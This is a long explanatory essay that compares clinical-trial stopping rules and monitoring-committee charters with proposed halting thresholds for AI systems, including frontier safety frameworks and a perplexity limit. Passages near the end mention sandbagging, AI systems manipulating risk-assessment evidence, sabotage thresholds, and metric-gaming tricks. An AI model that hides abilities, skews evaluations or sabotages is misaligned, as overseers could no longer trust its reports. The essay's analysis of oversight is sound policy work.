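The boundaries described so far treat benefit and harm alike, but the FDA says that committees should usually demand less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. The agency acknowledges the drawback that repeated safety checks can falsely suggest harm, just as repeated checks for benefit can falsely suggest benefit.

The argument for requiring less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit is that the two mistakes have different consequences. A committee that wrongly stops for benefit may expose very many patients to a useless drug and its side effects. A false halt, which stops something that was acceptably safe, usually leaves patients with the treatment they already had. Volunteers also have a strong claim not to be harmed just to make the evidence more precise. The torcetrapib board acted on a z-score of 2.7. At the second of five looks, that would have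 been too weak to claim benefit under either O'Brien-Fleming or Haybittle-Peto, but few people would want a committee to let patients keep dying until the z-score reached the O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 3.23.

The argument weakens when the drug may also do a lot of good, because stopping by mistake would then deprive patients of a valuable treatment. The FDA makes an exception when a benefit on the main outcome seems to be emerging, in which case it may be right to establish a harmful side effect more firmly before stopping. There was later disagreement in ADAPT, a trial of painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease, over how far the asymmetry should go.

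The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can happen when nobody expects a treatment to do harm. Heart attack survivors who have extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors increasingly gave them drugs that suppress these beats. CAST tested whether three of the drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, prevented deaths. Some doctors thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo, which made recruitment difficult. The investigators were so sure the drugs would help that they planned a one-sided test, which can show only benefit.

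The CAST monitoring board met in March 1987, three months before the first patient joined. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the board asked for stronger proof of benefit, cutting the permitted error from 5% to 2.5%, and for a boundary for harm. In this first part of CAST, the two boundaries were symmetric. Each allowed 1.25% of error to accumulate in proportion to the number of events and reserved the other 1.25% for the end of the trial. The board called the harm boundary "advisory" because it did not want to be bound by it.

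Hoping to stay objective, the board also chose to see the results labeled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y", without knowing which was the active treatment and which was the placebo. In September 1988 it learned that 3 of 576 patients on Drug X and 19 of 571 on Drug Y had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest. These 22 events were about 5% of the 425 it expected. The z-score was −3.43, past the harm boundary of −3.22 that the spending plan would have set. The board decided that it would not stop the trial whichever group was on placebo, and stayed blind.

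By the following January the trend was more extreme, and the centre that handled the data alerted the sponsor, a US government health institute. The board held a conference call on March 2, 1989. DeMets and Friedman write that the members learned on this call that Drug Y was the active treatment, although the University of Washington lecture dates this to their April meeting. By April there had been 48 events, 35 of them on the active drugs. The board had by then cut its expected total to 300 events, so the information fraction was 0.16. The z-score was −3.22, past the boundary of −2.97.

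The board was shocked, and looked for an explanation other than the drugs. The pills were correctly labelled, the two groups had been alike at the start, and the harm was not confined to one type of patient. The harm seemed to come from encainide and flecainide, and the board recommended stopping both. The CAST *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients taking one of these two drugs, compared with 22 among 725 on the matching placebos, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

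If the board had stopped in September, when the count was 19 against 3, its evidence would later have weakened. A search of the hospitals' records found events that nobody had yet reported, which changed the September count to 22 against 10, too small a difference to cross the boundary. Doctors who already believed in the drugs might then have dismissed the halt. But patients stayed on the drugs while the board waited, and the corrected counts imply that roughly 13 patients on the active drugs and 3 on placebo died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest between the two meetings.

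The coding made the September decision needlessly hard. Had Drug Y been the placebo, the same numbers would have been evidence of a very large benefit, which requires strict proof. Because it was not, they were evidence of harm, and less proof was needed. A board that does not know whether a difference favors the treatment cannot tell which standard to apply. The University of Washington lecture also advises against blinding boards, arguing that blinding gives members' preconceptions more influence.

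The trial continued with moricizine alone, as CAST-II, and this time the board allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding benefit. It again chose to see coded data. The investigators also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment, when doctors checked whether the drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats. By April 1991 there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine in those two weeks and 3 on placebo. This did not cross the harm boundary, and the board, now unblinded, voted to continue for three months. By July there had been 15 deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02) after adjusting for the repeated looks at the data. The chance of showing a benefit in the main trial had also fallen below 10%, and the board recommended stopping.

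### Stopping a trial that is going nowhere

That last figure was the main trial's conditional power. Committees use conditional power to judge whether a trial is futile, meaning very unlikely to succeed even if completed. Stopping for futility spares patients a drug that probably does not work and frees money for other research. The main risk is abandoning a drug that works.

The calculation follows from the B-value. The final z-score is the current B-value plus whatever the rest of the trial adds. If θ is the z-score that the trial would be expected to reach at the end, the remaining part has a mean of θ(1 − t) and a variance of 1 − t. With a final threshold of 1.96,

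conditional power = 1 − Φ([1.96 − B(t) − θ(1 − t)] / √(1 − t))

Everything in this formula is known except θ, which someone has to assume. Suppose that halfway through the 500-death trial, 125 patients have died in each group, so B = 0. If the drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, as the planners hoped, θ is 3.24 and conditional power is 32%. If the second half goes like the first, θ is 0 and conditional power is 0.3%. A committee that stops when conditional power is below 20% would therefore continue under the first assumption but stop under the second.

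The dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen tested with Eisai, centred on such an assumption. Two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, compared a low dose and a high dose with placebo. Their plan called for a futility analysis once about half the patients had finished. The statisticians would calculate conditional power separately for each trial, but assume that the remaining patients in both would benefit by the average effect seen across the two trials so far. If conditional power was below 20%, the trial could be declared futile.

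The analysis used data up to December 2018 from 945 patients in ENGAGE and 803 in EMERGE, according to Technology Networks' *Scientists Left Perplexed at Latest Alzheimer's Drug Data*. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo, while in ENGAGE they had declined 15% more. Averaging the two results made the drug look almost useless and obscured the more promising one. Biogen (2019) announced in March that it was stopping both trials because the independent committee's analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed, not because of safety concerns.

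While the committee was analysing the data, another 179 patients finished EMERGE and 139 finished ENGAGE. About six months after the halt, Biogen announced that the fuller data showed the high dose had succeeded in EMERGE. EMERGE measured decline on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher is worse. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that scores rose by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose. ENGAGE still showed no benefit. Researchers who analysed the final data with the company argued that the trials should never have been stopped, because the futility rule was based on the false assumption that the effect would be similar in both trials and stable over time.

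Others thought that the halt had been right, or at least that Biogen could not undo it by reanalysing the data. Knopman, Jones and Greicius (2021) pointed out in *Failure to demonstrate efficacy of aducanumab* that the case for the drug rested on analyses devised after the trials had ended. The FDA approved the drug even though, according to a case study from the University of Washington (2022), its outside advisers cast no votes in favour when they met in November 2020. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the advisers considered the evidence weak and wanted another trial.

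The critics have the stronger argument about efficacy. A useless drug tested in two trials has about twice the usual chance of succeeding in at least one, and there was no good reason to believe EMERGE over ENGAGE. But Biogen's side has a point about the rule, which gave a poor forecast even though nobody broke it, because one of its assumptions was wrong. The halt also removed the best way to find out whether the drug worked, since only 55% of the patients had completed the study. The planners could have required the committee to repeat the calculation without pooling the trials, and to let them continue if the two results disagreed.

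### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

A boundary limits how often a useless drug appears to work, but it does not make the estimated effect accurate. Suppose the drug in the imaginary trial truly lowers the death rate by 25%. Under Pocock's boundary, the trial can stop at the first look only if at least 63 of the first 100 deaths are on placebo, a reported reduction of about 41% or more. Under O'Brien-Fleming, at least 73 must be on placebo, a reduction of about 63% or more. If the trial stops at this look, it will overstate the benefit, because an estimate close to 25% would not have crossed either boundary.

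Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the exaggeration in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that had addressed the same 63 questions without stopping early. The reviewers who matched the trials did not see the results. For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others, so a ratio below 1 means that the stopped trials showed a larger benefit.

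The relative risk in trials stopped early averaged 0.71 times that in completed trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If completed trials showed that a treatment lowers a risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically report a reduction of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled completed trials found no statistically significant benefit. The gap was widest in small trials, with a ratio of 0.37 for stopped trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. Of the 91 stopped trials, 69 had planned a stopping rule, most often O'Brien-Fleming (22 trials), but having a formal boundary made no clear difference to the ratio after adjustment for the number of events.

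Statisticians objected strongly to the comparison. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) called the result "both predictable and uninformative". Even if every trial of a drug were perfectly designed, chance would make some results larger than others. The trials with the largest results are the ones that stop early, so removing them leaves a comparison group whose results are too small on average. The three statisticians argued that estimates from trials with stopping rules have negligible bias overall, and that leaving the stopped trials out of a summary of the evidence would itself create bias. In a separate letter, Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor compared the method to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group after a trial and then announcing that the treatment works.

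Bassler and colleagues had also compared the stopped trials with all the trials on each question, including the stopped ones. Including them largely answers the objection about the comparison group, and the ratio was still 0.85. At that ratio, a true risk reduction of 20% would appear as 32%. They suspected that the published record contains too many early successes, partly because an apparent success discourages further trials. If so, even the average across all the trials is too favourable.

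The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that a trial stopped early tends to overstate the benefit, but they considered the bias modest and noted that statisticians can correct for it, although they do so less often than they should. Bassler's warning is sound for a doctor who has only one such trial to go on, especially if there were few events. But the 0.71 figure probably overstates the problem, because the method exaggerates the contrast. The bias also doesn't show that the committees were wrong to stop. If a drug clearly saves lives, it would be hard to justify leaving patients on placebo to find out whether it prevents 20% of deaths or 30%.

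Bassler and colleagues think estimates of harm are just as vulnerable to exaggeration when a trial stops early. After a halt on safety grounds, the first published figures may therefore overstate the danger, even when the halt was right.

### A guide for the committee and a check for outsiders

No boundary can take account of everything a committee sees. A drug might cross the boundary for benefit just as an unexpected side effect appears, or another trial might report a conflicting result. Ellenberg writes that committees therefore treat boundaries as guidelines, but should be ready to follow them unless something unforeseen changes the balance of benefit and risk. She argues that members who doubt the effect is as large as it looks should not ignore a boundary for that reason alone, because they should have asked for a stricter one at the start.

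A committee that continues after the drug has crossed the boundary for benefit does not raise the risk of a false positive, since the drug still has to pass a later test. But if it stops for benefit before the drug reaches the boundary, that risk can exceed 5%. Stopping early for harm does not create false claims of benefit, which is one reason boards can treat the harm boundary as advisory, as the CAST board did. The decision to stop can still be a mistake, though, and a sponsor might suspect that the members acted out of fear.

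Outsiders can learn a lot from a published boundary without seeing any results. They can calculate the error rate with free software, and check from the dates that the committee agreed to the boundary before its first look. If the 500-death trial stops at the second look because the results crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, outsiders know that z was at least 3.23 and that the groups differed by at least 46 deaths. A drug with no effect would produce a gap that large at that look in only about one in 800 trials.

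A decision to continue also reveals something about the interim data. Under O'Brien-Fleming, a trial that continues after the first look could still have a gap of up to 44 deaths in 100, so outsiders learn almost nothing. Under Pocock, they would know that the gap was no more than 24. A published futility rule reveals more, because continuing suggests that conditional power is above the threshold. Strict early boundaries are therefore better at keeping interim data secret as well as at preventing false positives.

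These inferences hold only if the committee followed the rule. If it stopped on its own judgement, outsiders can infer from the boundary only that the evidence had not reached the agreed level, and they need some other reason to accept the decision. They also have to trust the counts, which in CAST changed once the late reports came in. In a trial, everyone can agree on what a death is, but it is much less clear what an overseer of an AI system should count.

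## What would a stopping boundary for an AI system look like?

Developers of advanced AI already have something like stopping boundaries, but they mostly define them by what a model can do, so a model can reach one before it has harmed anyone. After a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers use these frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A typical capability threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

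### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal threshold as an if-then rule. The developer chooses a measurable sign of danger and pairs it with a measurable standard of protection. If a model shows the sign, the protection has to meet the standard. If the developer cannot achieve that, it pauses development or deployment.

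Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. In risk analysis, the area that includes thresholds, the median was 17%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still have scored only 39% in this area, lower than in any of the other three. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as a pause.

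The scores measure companies' written policies, not their conduct, and the standard is harsh for policies this new. But outsiders can check a decision against a boundary only if it is clear when a model has crossed it. Vagueness also weakens the law. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

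Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. In the original version, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
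|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse and theft |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Let a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred or so leading specialists | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection |
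| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its systems' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Strengthen security, log all critical development work, test its systems' alignment and publish externally reviewed risk reports |

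None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic promises a delay only if it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

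Its reason for the change is that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Drug trials rarely face this problem. When Pfizer stopped torcetrapib, patients in the trial could not get the same drug from a competitor, whereas users of a withdrawn AI model may find a similar one elsewhere within weeks. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the halt depend on a judgement about competitors' secret projects, which is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

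Only the automated research threshold comes with numbers. A "competitive cost" means within a factor of five of what the staff cost. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain. Even then, Anthropic has to judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the speed-up. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these changes, but a trial sponsor that redefined its boundary while results were coming in would have trouble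 persuading anyone that the results had not influenced the new definition.

### A boundary for a system in use

Once an AI system is in use, an overseer can count its failures. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that manages customers' files, and a serious incident is a session in which the agent destroys data without permission. Before launch, the overseer decides that 2 serious incidents per million sessions would be tolerable and 6 would not.

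If incidents arrive independently at a rate of r per million sessions, the probability of exactly k incidents in t million sessions is e^(−rt) × (rt)^k / k!, which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two rates explain the count. It is the probability of the count at the feared rate of 6 divided by its probability at the tolerable rate of 2, which simplifies to 3^k × e^(−4t). Taking the natural logarithm gives a running score:

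log likelihood ratio = k ln 3 − 4t

Each incident adds about 1.1 to the score, and each million sessions subtracts 4. The overseer halts the system when the score reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, where the count is 20 times as probable at the feared rate as at the tolerable one. After one million sessions, six incidents give a score of 2.6, so the system keeps running, but seven give 3.7 and the overseer halts it.

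| Sessions (millions) | Incidents expected at the tolerable rate | Incidents expected at the feared rate | Incidents needed for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 21 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

With this rule, a system that has the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being halted, even if the overseer checks after every session for years. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system is dangerous, so that her money always equals the likelihood ratio. Each incident triples it, and a million sessions without an incident shrink it to about a fifty-fifth. If the true rate is 2 per million sessions, the odds are fair, and she cannot turn her $1 into more than $1 on average. If she plans to quit when she reaches $20 and has a probability p of getting there, her average takings are at least 20p dollars, so p is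 at most 1/20. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general version of this result in 1939.

Statisticians call such a rule anytime-valid. Trial boundaries are designed for a trial of known length, but a deployed system has no planned end. Because the rule's guarantee covers every moment at once, an AI overseer can also check more often as soon as something looks wrong, which a trial committee using a spending formula can't do. The rule requires slightly more evidence than a single test. After one million sessions, it requires seven incidents for a halt, while a single test done at that point, at the usual 5% level, would require six.

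The actual chance of a false halt is about 3.5%, because the score usually jumps past 3.0 instead of landing on it. If the true rate is 6 serious incidents per million sessions, the score rises by an average of 2.6 per million sessions, and the halt comes after 1.2 to 1.6 million sessions on average. A service with 100,000 sessions a day would run for roughly two weeks and have seven to nine serious incidents before the halt. If that is too slow, an overseer can accept more false halts, for the same reason that trial committees usually require less proof of harm than of benefit. If the permitted chance of a false halt were 10%, six incidents in the first million sessions would be enough to trigger a halt.

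The rule is less likely to halt a system that is only moderately worse than tolerable. The score drifts upward only if the true rate is above about 3.6 per million. At a rate of 3 per million, 50% above what the overseer meant to accept, the rule has only about a 32% chance of ever halting the system. One remedy is to calculate the likelihood ratio for several feared rates, such as 3, 6 and 20 per million, and halt when the average of these ratios reaches 20. The guarantee still holds because splitting a stake among several fair bets is still a fair bet.

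A rule of this kind would help an overseer that must keep its evidence secret. Incident logs might expose customers' files or show others how to repeat the incident. The overseer could instead publish the rule before launch, then publish k and t when it halts the system. Outsiders could use these numbers to confirm that the system had crossed the boundary, but they could not check the overseer's count.

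### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

The 82 deaths on torcetrapib were alarming only because there had been 51 in the comparison group. An AI overseer usually has no such group and has to assume a tolerable rate. If the file-managing agent attracts customers with messier files, incidents may rise even though the agent has not changed. A developer can sometimes create a comparison by randomly giving some users the previous version, but this will not reveal a flaw that both versions share. Tests of dangerous capabilities can also have a control group. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of key steps towards a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution.

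The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. If somebody posts a prompt online that makes the agent delete files, ten customers might lose data in an afternoon. The overseer needs to decide beforehand whether that counts as one incident or ten, because ten incidents would force a halt at any point in the first 1.9 million sessions, while a single incident never could. Incidents may also go unnoticed. If the company's monitoring catches only half of them, a system with the feared rate of 6 will appear to have a rate of 3, and the chance of a halt falls from certainty to 32%. Trial staff occasionally report a death late, as in CAST, but they seldom miss half the deaths.

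Counting incidents is useless for harms so severe that one would be too many. If n million sessions pass without a catastrophe, the overseer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n per million sessions. Ruling out a rate of one per billion would therefore take about three billion sessions without a catastrophe. This is the best argument for capability thresholds, which developers can apply before release, when only testers have seen the danger.

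Capability tests can also fail to detect abilities that a model has. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. A more capable model might also hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A drug like torcetrapib cannot change its effects in response to monitoring, but Anthropic warns that, past its automated research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

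Test results are better evidence of danger than of safety. If a model designs a working pathogen under supervision, it clearly has that ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Outsiders should therefore find it easier to accept a halt based on a positive test than a decision to continue based on a negative one.

Finally, an AI developer would lose money from a halt, yet it typically chooses the tests, runs them and decides how much effort to put into them. Pfizer, by contrast, did not count the deaths in its own trial.

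### The proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a boundary that looks much more like those used in trials, because it is a single number that a developer can track throughout training. The number is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. If p₁, p₂, … , pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n fragments that actually came next in a test text, then

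loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. A lower number means better prediction.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures, which it measures on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the 2022 model, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. This is equivalent to perplexity falling from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches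 a concrete milestone.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

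Where the limit is set matters a great deal because the loss is now falling quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Developers would now reach a limit 0.05 below the current level in about four months, rather than the more than two years it would have taken at the old pace, which leaves little time to develop the monitoring that is supposed to come first.

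Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, takes a stronger example from Kaplan's figures. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

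Trial researchers have the same trouble with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters. Torcetrapib raised good cholesterol and the CAST drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but both increased deaths. Monitoring boards caught this because they also counted deaths. An AI model's loss is two steps removed from harm, since it stands in for capability, which stands in for danger.

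Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A less drastic trick would be to have the model give 5% of its probability at every step to a meaningless symbol, which would raise its loss by 0.05 without changing its ranking of the real options. That would appear to undo more than two years of progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025. An auditor with access to the training code would quickly spot either trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect harder cases, such as a company that changes how it splits text into fragments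 or trains its model to predict several fragments at once.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan called possibly "a more dangerous path". Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants to track how much AI contributes to building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

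Larsen and colleagues describe a further problem they call overhang. While a limit holds, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them in their largest models. If somebody then lifted or broke the limit, capabilities could jump. Trial committees have never had to plan for this, because a drug does not become more potent while its trial is halted. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because even a temporary delay provides extra time, and they would like it to restrict research on new pretraining methods too.

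The companies disagree less than they appear to. Pachocki mentioned other measurements from the start and listed progress outside pretraining among the idea's weaknesses. Kaplan's figures are a convincing case against using loss alone, but not against combining it with a test of the finished model and requiring developers to stop when they reach either limit.

A loss figure also suits an overseer who must keep evidence secret, because it reveals nothing about how to make a weapon or attack a computer. It does reveal something to competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the measurements "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought it was still worth doing (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

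However, outsiders cannot reproduce the figure. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. Publishing the test text would not solve this, because models could then train on it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together one test set for every company, and they support the proposal on the assumption that a reasonable third party would judge compliance. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators working inside the companies, while neither of the OpenAI essays provides for outside checks.

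## What must be written down before the evidence arrives?

Any stopping rule needs someone independent to apply it. It is much easier to agree on that person's powers before the results come in, because once people know which way the results are going, almost any change of procedure favours one side. In a clinical trial, the charter sets out these powers. The FDA wants every committee member to accept it before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols.

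The FDA's 2024 draft guidance lists the minimum contents of a charter. DAMOCLES, the large British project that found near-unanimous support for confidentiality, published a fuller template in the Lancet in 2005.

### The clauses of a trial charter

The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the members, and could choose people who are unlikely to object. The charter therefore sets out the criteria for membership and the reasons for them, which makes an odd choice easier to notice. It also distinguishes voting from non-voting members. Expertise matters as much as character, because a committee without a good statistician may not realise that an analysis is misleading. The FDA also wants some members, above all the chair, to have experience of such committees.

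The clause on conflicts of interest covers money first. A member with a stake in the sponsor has a reason to favor a bad drug, and one with a stake in a competitor has a reason to oppose a good one, so the FDA advises against continuing financial ties to either. It also considers people unsuitable, in most cases, if they have strong views about the treatment. Under the DAMOCLES template, members declare such views and any career interest in the treatment. The FDA admits that a very strict definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with companies in their field. Members who also sit on the committee of a competing trial could carry secret results from one trial to the other, so the charter has to include a way to handle this conflict.

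A quorum is the number of members who must be present for a decision to count. Without one, a chair could call a meeting when the likely dissenters are away. The FDA wants the quorum to specify which disciplines must be represented, as well as how many members. Under the DAMOCLES template, a depleted committee can meet only if at least one clinician and one statistician are present, and the chair should normally be among those attending. The template also suggests that the chair speak last, so that the other members do not simply agree with the chair.

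The schedule stops anyone from choosing a convenient moment to look at the data, such as just after a run of good results. But a committee that is worried about deaths can't wait six months for its next scheduled meeting, so the charter also states when it may hold extra ones.

Several clauses specify who writes each data report, how it reaches the members, where they store it and who else may open it. These clauses guard against leaks and against a sponsor trying to control what the committee sees. The FDA therefore prefers a reporting statistician from outside the sponsoring company and allows the committee to request unplanned analyses. The committee should not decide whether a doubtful event counts as a heart attack, because its members know which treatment the patient received and this could bias their judgement.

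The charter also lists the recommendations the committee can make. Besides continuing or stopping the trial, it may recommend suspending enrolment until a doubt is resolved, dropping a dose, excluding a group of patients who seem to be at higher risk, or warning everyone in the trial. It must not redesign the trial after seeing unblinded results. A useless drug tested on several outcomes may well appear to affect one of them by chance, and a committee that could choose the main outcome afterwards could make the drug look successful. If evidence from outside the trial calls for a change of design, the sponsor should propose it, because the sponsor has not seen the unblinded results.

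When the committee recommends a change, the FDA advises it to give the sponsor a clear reason and only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. If the sponsor refuses, as it may, the DAMOCLES template provides for a meeting between the two sides, possibly chaired by an outside expert. This makes it harder for a sponsor to suppress unwelcome advice.

Minutes prevent people from inventing a better reason for a decision later. The committee keeps separate minutes for its open and closed sessions so that the sponsor can read the open minutes without learning anything from the closed ones.

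The last important clause covers removing members or disbanding the committee. A sponsor that expected a halt could replace the committee with a friendlier one. The FDA does not forbid this, but it wants the charter to include a removal procedure that requires telling the agency and explaining why. The sponsor would then have to justify the dismissal to the regulator that decides whether to approve its drug.

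### The Vioxx trial

In 1999 Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, hoping to show that its new painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was easier on the stomach than an older one, naproxen. Among the 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis in the trial, those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems. But by November 1, 1999, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart trouble, compared with 41 on naproxen, National Public Radio reported in 2006. The z-score, calculated as for torcetrapib, is about 3.5. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 trials.

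The committee let the trial continue and asked Merck to prepare a plan for analysing heart problems. Continuing was defensible because VIGOR had no placebo group, and naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does, making Vioxx look dangerous only by comparison. This explanation became harder to believe as the numbers grew. VIGOR ended with 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. To explain that difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does. In 2004 another trial found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events compared with placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

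By then the committee's independence was also in doubt. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues wrote in the BMJ in 2007 that the committee's chairman had disclosed family holdings of Merck shares worth about $70,000, and that Merck had given him a two-year consulting contract two weeks before the trial ended. Neither fact shows that money influenced the decision. The contract came after the committee had voted to continue, and members without any tie to Merck might have voted the same way. But the committee had voted in a closed session, so outsiders had little reason to trust the decision except the members' independence, which the shares and the contract made hard to believe in. The FDA's current advice would rule out both, but it does not clearly cover a sponsor that offers a member work after the trial ends. A charter could bar such work for a year or two.

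VIGOR also shows the problem with writing a rule late. The results Merck published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2000 omitted three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group, so the article reported 17 on Vioxx instead of 20. The journal's editors later explained that Merck had chosen the cut-off date for heart problems shortly before the trial ended, and had set it a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. If the original plan had named heart attacks as an outcome to monitor and set one cut-off date for all outcomes, there would have been much less to argue about.

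### How little AI law requires

Laws on AI contain few clauses of this kind. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system or service: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, a Vietnamese law and a California law.

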